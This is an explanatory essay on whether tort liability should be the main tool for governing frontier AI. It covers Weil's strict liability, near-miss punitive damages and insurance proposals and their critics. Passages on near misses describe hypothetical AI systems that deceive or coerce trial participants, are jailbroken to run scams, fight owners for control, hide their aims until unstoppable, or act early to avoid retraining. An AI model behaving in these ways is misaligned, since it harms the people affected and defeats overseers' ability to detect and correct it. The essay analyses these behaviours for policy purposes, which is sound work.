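# Tort Liability as the Main Tool for Governing Frontier AI: Proposals and Critics

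## How tort law makes companies pay for harm, and what frontier AI asks of it

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever caused it and collect money. It covers car crashes, medical malpractice, trespass and faulty appliances, but not broken contracts, which have their own rules. In the United States, state judges make most of it case by case, and legislatures sometimes change it by statute. Some legal scholars and advocates have recently argued that tort law should be the main tool for controlling the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples). The main alternative is ex ante regulation, which sets rules that a company must meet before or while it acts and that an agency enforces whether or not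 anyone gets hurt.

### Who pays for a collision

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist at a junction and breaks her leg. Most car collisions fall under negligence, as *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025) notes, so she can collect only if the driver failed to take reasonable care, for example because he was texting. If he was driving carefully, she bears the loss. Strict liability would make him pay in both cases because he caused the harm. If a defect made the brakes fail, products liability lets her sue the company that made or sold them. Since the driver was working, his employer is also liable for his negligence under a doctrine called respondeat superior. *Insuring Emerging Risks* says courts could plausibly extend this doctrine to AI agents that act on behalf of their designers or users.

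To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused the collision, and that she suffered a loss. A judge decides whether the duty exists and what it requires, and a jury usually decides whether the driver met it.

Only some of those four elements get harder to establish against an AI company. Duty looks fairly easy. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that everyone already owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Victims often turn to tort because they have no contract with the company. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, imagines a lawyer who copies a wrong answer from ChatGPT into a brief. The terms of service, which disclaimed OpenAI's liability in June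 2023, govern the lawyer's own complaint, but his client never agreed to them and can still try a tort claim. Breach is less clear, because courts rely on industry custom and earlier cases, and in 2024 there was little or no case law on the developers of general-purpose models. Causation may be the hardest element, since a user, and sometimes another firm that modified the model, often stands between the developer and the victim. As for loss, the law easily covers broken bones and damaged property but hardly covers a degraded news environment.

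Negligence is the default, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting. They generally also require that the activity be uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop this requirement.

Products liability mixes strict and negligence-like standards, despite its reputation for being strict, and the mix differs from state to state. A plaintiff can claim that the whole product line has a dangerous design, that her particular item was made incorrectly, or that the maker failed to warn her. In 2024 it was unsettled whether software counts as a "product", and the most common answer seemed to be that it does not unless it comes inside a physical object. Plaintiffs have still argued that it does. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone,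 2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a federal suit in New York in which a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. She sued the chatbot's maker but none of the users who typed the prompts, and she pleaded all three kinds of defect as well as negligence.

A winning plaintiff normally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to make her as well off as if the accident had never happened. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter. Current law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution's due process clause limits their size relative to the compensatory award, as law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview about his proposal to change those limits for AI.

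### Why paying for harm changes what a company does

Ordinary accident insurance compensates victims like the cyclist far more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the case for liability has to rest largely on incentives. The economist Steven Shavell makes that case in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) with a model simple enough to apply to the delivery van.

In a hypothetical example, a collision causes $100,000 of harm, and the delivery company can choose how much to spend on care for each trip.

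| Care on each trip | Cost of care | Chance of a collision | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 in 10,000 | $100 | $100 |
| A slower, safer route | $20 | 4 in 10,000 | $40 | $60 |
| Safer route and a second person in the cab | $50 | 3 in 10,000 | $30 | $80 |

Expected harm is the chance of a collision times the damage it does. The safer route is the best value because its $20 prevents $60 of expected harm, whereas spending another $30 on a second person prevents only $10 more. A company that pays for every collision bears the cost in the last column, so it picks the safer route without anyone telling it to. It has reason to keep spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. In symbols, with *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the chance of an accident and *h* for the harm, it minimizes *x + p(x)h*.

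Negligence leads to the same choice in this example. If courts treat the safer route as reasonable care, a company that takes it spends $20 and owes nothing to the people it hits, while a company that skips it faces $100 on average. But negligence requires courts to work out the right level of care and observe what the company did, whereas strict liability requires them only to observe the harm. When courts get either one wrong under negligence, companies may overspend on care to avoid being wrongly held liable.

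The two rules differ mainly in how many trips the van makes. Suppose the first trip of the day earns the company $150 before it pays for care, the second $90, the third $50, the fourth $30 and the fifth $10. A careful trip costs society $60, made up of $20 of care and $40 of expected harm, so only the first two trips are worth making. Under strict liability, the company bears the full $60 and stops after two. Under negligence, it bears only the $20 for care and makes four, while the town's cyclists bear the $40 of expected harm from each trip. The third and fourth trips together earn $80 but cost society $120.

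Courts could in principle call the extra trips negligent, but they mostly judge how carefully someone acted and seldom how much they did. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that is hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. With frontier AI, a jury can judge whether a company tested a model before releasing it, but would have a much harder time finding that the company was careless to build the model this year when safety methods might have been better the next. Much of the appeal of strict liability in this debate is that it would not require such a finding. Weil hopes liability would make a company with a doubtful model wait six months for better tools.

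Under strict liability, victims who know they will receive full compensation have less reason to avoid harm. The usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim collects nothing.

### Liability or regulation: Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four considerations that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better for a given activity.

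Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage when the company understands the danger better than an agency does. Most of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the labs, which favors liability, although Weil himself says that even the leading labs do not know how to build safe systems.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company with $1 billion in assets that risks doing $10 billion of harm has only $1 billion to lose, so it will take only as much care as that smaller loss justifies. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it also leads such companies to engage in too much risky activity. Remedies include minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and making a solvent party liable for harm caused by an insolvent one. Compulsory insurance is a related remedy. Frontier AI companies are reasonably able to pay for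 ordinary injuries but far less able to pay for catastrophes. Weil believes insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use.

**Whether the injurer can escape suit.** Some harms are hard to trace, or are spread over so many people that no one loses enough to sue. If only one harm in four leads to a judgment, damages must be four times the loss for the company to pay the full cost of the harm it causes. This is one economic argument for punitive damages. Tort law is poorly suited to frontier AI in this respect, because the victim of a password theft, for example, may never learn that a model helped the thief.

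**Administrative cost.** Courts act only after harm, while an agency has to inspect everyone all the time. Shavell (2012) concludes from this that negligence inherently costs less to enforce than regulation. But lawsuits are expensive, and by several estimates it costs a dollar or more to deliver each dollar that reaches a victim. For frontier AI, administrative cost probably favors liability only slightly, since an agency would have just a handful of developers to watch.

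Two of the four thus count against liability, at least for the largest harms, but a tally does not settle much. A formal companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives a better idea of how they combine. In the model, a company with assets *y* that could cause harm *h* and would face a suit with probability *q* behaves as though the harm were *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. A company worth $50 billion whose product could do $1 trillion of damage, with an 80% chance of a suit, would therefore take the care that suits a harm of $40 billion, or 4% of the real figure. Multiplying the damages would not make it more careful, because the original damages already exceed its assets.

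The model's regulator cannot tell one company's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard to fit the average, which is too strict for the safe companies and too lax for the dangerous ones. In the model, liability alone is best if every company is sure to face suit and able to pay. If liability creates a weaker but still substantial incentive, the best policy combines it with a regulatory standard lower than an agency working alone would choose, because the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies to exceed that standard. If the incentive is very weak, adding liability to regulation gains nothing.

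Frontier AI seems to fall under all three results, depending on the harm. For a fraud or a defamatory answer, the company can pay, but the harm may never be traced to it. For a disaster with a million deaths, the model's last case applies and safety depends on the agency. The assumption about the regulator is also less plausible here than it would be for delivery vans, since an agency with so few companies to supervise could study each one. Shavell also assumes that companies know how much harm they might do. He relaxes this in an extension, where companies that underestimate the danger take still less care. With frontier AI, experts disagree about the danger by orders of magnitude.

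### What a liability-first position claims

People who put liability first do so mainly because of Shavell's first consideration. Weil argues on AXRP that under a liability regime, the government does not need to know which steps make a system safe. Companies have to find out themselves, and they pay if they get it wrong. He does not claim that existing tort law already does this well, and his proposals would change it considerably.

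Weil accepts that some specific safety requirements may be worth having, provided they do not displace the right to sue. He would have Congress or a state write a savings clause into any new safety law, stating that the law leaves tort claims intact. Van der Merwe and colleagues also want both tort and regulation but reverse Weil's ranking. They call the role of tort important but subsidiary, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. The disagreement is therefore about which should be the main instrument and which should fill the gaps, and much of it depends on how much weight one gives to three objections.

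Uncompensable harm is the extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. After human extinction nobody would be left to sue, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes, and a catastrophe that stopped the courts from functioning would also prevent lawsuits. Even a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Defenders of liability as the main tool therefore need a way to charge companies for such risks before the harm happens.

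Litigation also takes years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before a court rules on what reasonable care means. The threat of a long and costly suit may still make companies more careful, but they could release several generations of models before the first precedent clarifies what the law requires.

The objection about innovation is to an assumption in the van example, that the company collects the whole value of each trip. Suppose each trip is also worth $20 to people who pay nothing for it. Three trips are then worth making, but strict liability still stops the company at two and negligence still lets it make four. Either rule produces $10 less value than three trips would. AI development plausibly has large benefits of this kind, and the larger they are, the worse strict liability looks. A company that cannot predict what juries will do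 may also stay out of a market where it would have done good. For activities like these, the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that it can be better to set safety standards in advance and let compliance reduce the penalties in a later lawsuit, or in some situations bar the lawsuit.

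## Gabriel Weil's framework: strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and scaled insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that the problem with relying on lawsuits is that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could collect a judgment. A company that paid for every ordinary injury would still bear only a small part of the risk it creates. Weil, who teaches at Touro University's law school, wants to close that gap with strict liability for training and deploying advanced systems, punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's capabilities.

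Weil's proposal has had the same three parts since 2024. He organized a talk at Harvard around them on February 27, 2026 (Harvard College, 2026), and the paper, now titled "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", is due out in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

### What a careful company escapes today

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does the usual safety training and testing before it releases a model. Someone then jailbreaks the model, using prompts to get around its safeguards, and runs a huge internet scam with it. The victims would probably lose a negligence suit, even if OpenAI's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because they could not name an established precaution that the company skipped. Arguing that OpenAI should not have released the model would rarely help them, just as the delivery van's extra trips would rarely count as negligence.

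Weil thinks products liability does little better. A plaintiff who claims a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. Liability for manufacturing defects, the only truly strict branch, might cover a model shipped with the wrong weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), but Weil is worried about a different kind of failure. Products liability would not apply to a company that uses its own model internally, because the company has not sold it.

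Weil leaves open that some negligence suits could succeed. Meta, for example, could lose if it skipped a standard precaution that Anthropic and Google DeepMind took. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks courts could repair negligence law instead of replacing it. When a model behaves much as a human criminal would, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. That change would help some of the victims Weil has in mind, though probably not those harmed when a model did what a malicious user asked.

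Weil also proposes two smaller changes. Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harms, and he wants them to read "foreseeable" broadly, since a developer may know that a system is dangerous without being able to predict how it will hurt someone. He would also raise damages for deaths, because American tort awards mostly leave out the value of a life to the person who lost it and so tend to fall below the $10 million per life that regulators use.

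### Training as an abnormally dangerous activity

If a pet tiger bites someone, its owner is liable even if the cage was good. Keeping tigers, like blasting, is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that judges often consult, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not a matter of common usage. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies.

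Weil considers the second condition clearly met because training and deploying frontier models takes so much computing power. That seems right for training, which only a few companies can afford. It is less obvious for deployment, since many firms license and use models, as a drug company might. The problem would disappear if courts dropped this condition, as Shavell urges.

The first condition is harder to meet. Foreseeability may no longer be difficult to show, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned share offering also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams. But companies have reasons to word prospectus warnings broadly, and a warning that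 something could happen does not establish how likely it is. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that the risk remaining after reasonable care is highly significant.

Weil thinks the evidence supports that finding but does not expect courts to reach it easily. When another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that he thought it "super unlikely" that AI would fit the definition, Weil objected and quoted his paper. In it, he calls the step "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and says that strict liability is not the likely outcome if courts apply existing doctrine mechanically. He thinks courts should take the step anyway if the arguments about extinction risk persuade them. The legal question therefore depends heavily on an unresolved scientific one. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case under an older name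 for the doctrine.

Even where it applies, the doctrine covers only harm that comes from what makes the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but a visitor who trips over its water bowl has to prove negligence. By the same reasoning, strict liability would probably cover harm from an AI system that deceives its users to reach a goal, but probably not harm from one that gets a date wrong. Several firms may also have handled the model before it caused harm, including ones that fine-tuned or resold it, and a court would have to decide whether each firm's own step was abnormally dangerous. In states with joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full award from any firm found liable, and that firm would have to recover the other liable firms' shares from them.

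### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone makes companies pay only for harms they can afford. To address larger harms, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. His standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, cannot recruit enough people honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them become seriously ill and sue. The system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued its goal in ways its makers and users did not want. This failure harmed only some patients, but the people who deployed the system could not have been sure beforehand that the harm would be so limited. A more patient system might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. Weil would make the defendant pay for the risk of that larger harm as well as for the illnesses.

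The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in 2023 in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson noted that this requires a long chain of unusual events and concluded that there should be many near misses for every full disaster. He therefore suggested strict liability, compulsory insurance and a damages formula,

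D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the victims' loss, M and F are constants for lawmakers to choose, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, theft and fighting the owners for control. With invented values of $10 million for both H and M and 3 for F, an incident with two warning signs would cost the company $180 million. One with all eight would cost about $131 billion.

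Hanson was less worried about foom than many others and wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk turned out to be small. Weil told AXRP that the formula looks arbitrary to him. It gives every warning sign the same weight, and several of them come in degrees, so juries would still have plenty of discretion. He prefers to aim directly at the size of the risk. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his own formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff should receive:

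S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, meaning their probability times the damage they would do. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory award, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how much the catastrophic risk falls when a company acts to reduce the ordinary harm. EP is 1 if halving the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

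An invented example shows how punitive damages for near misses make a company face the cost of a catastrophe before it happens. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, roughly a million deaths at $10 million each. The expected cost is $1 billion, but the company could never pay $10 trillion, so ordinary liability would make it count only a fraction of that. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm. Ignoring the elasticities for now, CT is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the compensatory awards for the near miss are 100 times CT. The punitive award is therefore 100 times the $1 billion expected cost, or $100 billion. When deciding whether to release the model, the company faces a 1% chance of paying that award. Its expected punitive damages are $1 billion, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe, which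 courts could not collect in full afterward.

The example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) does not divide the expected catastrophic harm by the chance of a lawsuit. Weil supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He multiplies the two catastrophe figures to get $2 billion and awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. But if the company had put the chance of this lawsuit at 1%, it would have counted only $20 million of the $2 billion when deciding whether to deploy. His formula gives the larger, correct award if CT is the harm expected at the time of release, which is how he defines it. Elsewhere in the same post, however, he describes estimating CT as working out how much harm the system actually did, which would make the award 100 times too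 small in this example. Any statute that adopted the formula would have to specify which meaning of CT applies.

Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and use safety tests to estimate, for each, the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each gives a minimum, since the list will miss some routes. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable person with the company's information would have thought when the company trained or released the model, so the jury should not raise it merely because something later went wrong.

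That rule also gives developers a reason not to test for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and under Weil's formula a worrying test result would be used to calculate damages. Weil's wording partly guards against this, because it also counts information that the company "reasonably should have had", but a jury would then have to guess the results of tests that nobody ran.

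### Could a court award it, and could a company pay it?

Punitive damages of $100 billion on top of $100 million in compensatory damages would be a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensatory damages. The Court set no fixed ceiling, but said that few awards with a ratio above single digits would satisfy due process, and that 1 to 1 might be the limit when compensatory damages are already substantial. Weil's clinical trial example, at 200 to 1, would also exceed the 145 to 1 ratio that the Court rejected.

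At a 9-to-1 ratio, the victims in the invented example could collect at most $900 million in punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $9 million to the company, less than 1% of the $1 billion it should count.

Weil says that some precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of actual damages. The best known is probably *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. That sounds close to Weil's near-miss reasoning. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone killed in a catastrophe. Weil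 hopes that a statute would satisfy the Court by giving companies fair notice of what they might owe. Notice would meet one of the Court's concerns, but it would not obviously let juries punish a company for endangering people outside the lawsuit.

The other limit is money, because each award must cover a larger share of the same $1 billion as near misses become less likely.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | Ratio to $100 million of compensatory damages | Share of a company worth $2 trillion |
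|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 100 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 1% | $100 billion | 1,000 to 1 | 5% |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | 10,000 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | 100,000 to 1 | 500% |

The last column uses the reported valuation for Anthropic's share offering, which Common Dreams puts near $2 trillion. The company hopes to raise more than $100 billion, and the award in the second row would take roughly all of it. A leading developer could probably survive that award, although a valuation is not cash, and a near miss would presumably reduce it. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it in contracts it cannot cancel. The company could pay at most a fifth of the award in the last row.

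Weil's rule of thumb in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they fall far short of that. The invented example has 100 near misses per catastrophe, so with about $10 billion of insurance, punitive damages would cover a $1 trillion catastrophe but not a $10 trillion one.

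### Insurance, and who could enact what

Insurance is meant to ensure that money to pay damages exists before anything goes wrong. In Weil's version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much coverage, instead of simply approving or refusing the model. More dangerous abilities would therefore require more coverage. The company could release the model if it found an insurer willing to sell a policy it could afford, or investors willing to put up the capital. The requirement also helps with companies that do not believe in the danger, because an insurer with its own money at stake should be more cautious. Weil's example on AXRP was Meta, where Yann LeCun, then a leading scientist, dismissed extinction risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably would not work without liability,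 since a company that would not owe damages has nothing to insure.

The size of the insurance market is a problem. Weil's paper assumed that companies could insure losses up to $1 trillion, about 100 times where he thinks current policies stop. He would start with a low limit, raise it for any company that showed it had bought more coverage, and count expected harm above the limit toward punitive damages. But if the regulator requires coverage for a $100 billion punitive award and nobody sells it, the requirement effectively bans any company whose investors will not supply the money. California and New York do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so a statute would have to address that too. In a LessWrong post also titled *Foom Liability*, one reader of Hanson's proposal said he first took it for a near-total ban on building human-level AI but came to prefer it to a ban or a pause. He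 suggested requiring $10 billion to $100 billion in coverage.

State courts could adopt strict liability for frontier AI on their own, case by case, without changing the rules for anyone else. They could also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but not for AI alone, since that requirement applies throughout tort law. Weil thinks they are unlikely to do so. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should depend on how often an injurer escapes liability, but courts have not adopted their approach. Weil suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express disapproval, which conflicts with punishing a company that was not careless.

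A legislature could make that change for AI alone. Only a legislature could require insurance or send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, as Weil also proposes. Hanson later suggested something similar, with most of the money beyond the victims' losses going to a much wider group. A statute also works sooner. Weil stresses that companies change their behavior because they expect to pay, and courts cannot announce a rule before the first case reaches them. He therefore favors legislation, even though his argument is about tort law. Removing the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would take a Supreme Court decision.

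### If nobody is left to sue

The Common Dreams article uses corporate law to argue against relying on liability. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the state grants this protection on the understanding that someone will insure, regulate or compensate the harm their companies do. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on money being able to repair the damage afterwards. Money can't repair a catastrophe, so the article calls for licenses, independent testing and the power to stop a company before it acts.

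Weil's framework makes the company pay earlier but does not fully remove this objection. In the invented example, $100 billion goes to the people harmed in the near miss, and the million people who were also at risk receive nothing. If the company expects to earn $5 billion from the model, it can accept the $1 billion expected cost and release it. Society then bears a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths because the release is profitable, and most of the people exposed to the risk never had a say. Calculating damages more accurately will not satisfy someone who thinks no company may impose such a risk, whatever it pays.

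Weil's main reply is that near-miss awards are meant to make companies as careful as they would be if they bore the whole loss. The awards can do that even if they compensate no victims of the catastrophe. He also denies that regulators avoid the problem. An agency that licenses any frontier model accepts some risk of disaster, and it needs at least a rough estimate of that risk to decide which precautions are worth their cost. It has to make that estimate before the model fails, whereas a jury can look at how it failed. The only way to accept no risk is a ban, which Weil considers politically unlikely in the United States and extremely hard to enforce worldwide.

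I find that reply fairly convincing for a disaster with a million deaths.

The case for near-miss damages is weaker for extinction. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so a one in a million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would have to be $8 trillion, four times what the $2 trillion company is worth. The company could pay the full award only if the chance of a near miss were at least 4%, or 40,000 times the chance of extinction. Insurers would not fill the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats existential risks as plainly uninsurable on the commercial market.

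### Trout's criticisms, and companies that remove only the warnings

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four criticisms of punitive damages for risks that merely correlate with a catastrophe. The first is that they are unprecedented, may violate due process, and would require a change across all of tort law. A statute limited to AI would avoid changing the rest of tort law, but it might still violate due process.

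Trout also expects courts' estimates of the risk to be improvised, to vary widely, and to miss much of the available information. Weil answers that juries need not be accurate as long as their awards are not consistently too high or too low, because a company deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award. This argument holds only if the company can pay every award in full. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, which is also the most the company can pay, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average verdict is correct, but the company pays either $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of $60 billion.

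Another criticism is that liability gives companies such an indirect incentive to make their models safe that they may see good lawyers as a less risky investment than safety measures. This is plausible because a legal team that persuaded a jury to award $90 billion instead of $100 billion would save its client $10 billion. Weil could answer that insurers would base premiums on a model's safety long before any trial, but this depends on insurers being willing to cover awards of this size.

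Trout would replace the lawsuits with a government program. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts that rewards honest and informative answers. The fee would be due whether or not a near miss occurred. Trout concedes that the government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so the program could only deter one.

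Weil's doubts about taxing AI apply here. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, he told AXRP, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If the government could measure that danger in advance, it could simply decide which models to allow. Trout tries to measure it with a survey, though he acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The choice between Weil's and Trout's approaches depends largely on whether paid experts judge a model's danger better before release than a jury does after a failure, and on whether a failure occurs that a jury can judge.

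Trout's remaining and most serious criticism is that incidents correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find. A company could also make them harder to find by training its model until no one noticed it deceiving people, while the underlying tendency remained. Lawsuits would become rare, but the catastrophic risk would not change. Weil told AXRP that this possibility worries him.

Weil's formula has two defenses against a company that makes near misses rarer without reducing the catastrophic risk. The first is that the award rises as near misses become less likely. If the company halves the chance of a near miss, the award doubles, so its expected punitive damages stay the same. In the invented example, this holds until the chance falls to 0.05%, when the award reaches $2 trillion, the company's full value. Below that, making near misses rarer does save the company money. If punitive damages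 are limited to nine times compensatory damages, this defense never works, because punitive damages can then change only when compensatory damages do.

The elasticities are the other defense. Suppose a model is certain to do $50 million of harm through false statements about people and $50 million by deceiving trial participants. Halving the first harm would not affect the catastrophic risk (an elasticity of 0), while halving the second would halve it (an elasticity of 1). The average is 0.5, so the formula gives the people harmed by false statements no punitive damages and the trial participants the full amount. Reducing the false statements would then save the company only the ordinary damages. But the elasticity depends on which precautions the company would take. If the cheapest way to reduce deception is to train the model not to get caught, the true elasticity for the trial participants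 is also close to zero. A jury would have to determine this for a system that its makers do not fully understand.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not work against uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses, and that developers would then have too little reason to reduce them. The obvious example is a system capable enough to hide its aims until it can no longer be stopped. He sees reasons to expect some warnings anyway. Some systems will have narrow or short-term goals and will not mind being caught, and others will try to take control and fail. A system might also act too early because it expects its developers to retrain it. Punitive damages can work even if few or no such cases occur, as long as companies expect them to be likely enough.

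Weil told AXRP that he does not know how probable the different kinds of harm are, or whether some of them have no near misses at all. If there were strong reasons to think near misses unlikely, he would consider a backstop in which an agency approves models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

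## Main tool or supplement: the 2024 debate in Lawfare

Weil would bring in agency approval only if near misses turned out to be rare. In a May 2024 article for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, Van der Merwe and colleagues argued for relying first on an agency and only second on lawsuits. Weil replied there the same year. Much of their disagreement is about who should judge whether a doubtful model is safe enough, and when.

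### The case for putting tort second

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law is worth having even alongside a good regulator. An agency has to keep its rules up to date with the technology, while a court can judge each accident on its own facts. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks one risks damages on top of any fine. The threat of damages helps most where inspectors would struggle to notice the breach. A company that obeys every rule can still lose in court if it skipped a precaution that the rest of the industry takes.

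They nevertheless think tort law has too many gaps to be the main tool. They argue that victims may be unable to trace the harm, awards may exceed a company's assets, lawsuits are slow, and strict liability may discourage useful innovation. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, so a company might escape an award it could have paid. Harm spread over many victims or several jurisdictions is also hard to litigate.

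Another gap is expertise, since judges and juries may not understand the technology well enough to say whether a developer was careful, or even whether an AI system caused the injury. Courts normally rely on expert witnesses and industry standards for this, but many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also compare the release of models to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the company most eager to release models may be the one that most underestimates their danger. Liability cannot correct this by itself, because it works through the company's own estimate of what it will have to pay.

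Their proposed changes to tort law mostly aim to make it clearer. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, and reasonable safeguards would have stopped him. Courts now tend to excuse the developer if it could not have foreseen the misuse, but "foreseeable" is a flexible word, and some courts have protected gun makers from suits even when the misuse was foreseeable. A statute could settle how this doctrine applies to AI. It could also change who has to prove what, divide damages between the developer and the firms that modified the model, allow larger damages for especially reckless conduct, and list the precautions that reasonable care requires.

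A statute could also counter the incentive negligence law gives companies not to look for dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and record risks, counting this work as evidence of care, or imposing strict liability for some risks.

### What Weil accepts and what he disputes

Weil starts with the economic argument that the developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, while other people bear much of the risk. He argues that making the developer pay for that risk addresses the problem directly. He accepts more of the criticism than the title of his reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, might suggest.

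| Limit of tort law | Weil's answer |
|---|---|
| Victims cannot trace the harm | Partly accepts it, but expects most AI harms to be traceable enough |
| The harm exceeds what the company can pay | Accepts it for current law; would add punitive damages for near misses |
| Disinformation and election interference | Accepts it; wants other policies for these |
| Courts develop the law too slowly | Accepts it; wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance |
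| Overconfident companies release anyway | Accepts it; would require insurance |
| Courts lack technical expertise | Mostly disputes it; strict liability asks less of courts, and the parties can call experts |
| Strict liability discourages innovation | Disputes it; would subsidize research that benefits others |

He also thinks direct regulation may be warranted to protect models from foreign intelligence services, since a lab may be unable to keep their hackers out no matter how much it stands to lose.

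The remaining disagreement is about what agencies can know. Weil expects regulation to reduce innovation more than liability would for the same gain in safety, because an agency knows less than the labs and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules also work best for precautions that already exist. The most valuable precautions for very capable systems may not have been invented yet, and an agency cannot order a company to use those. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for them.

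Weil says that van der Merwe and colleagues concede that only strict liability has this effect. Their article is a little more favorable to negligence than he suggests. They write that negligence liability can also push a company beyond what regulation requires, for example when the company falls short of its industry's own standards. That would help spread good practices but would do little to create new ones, so Weil's point about invention still holds.

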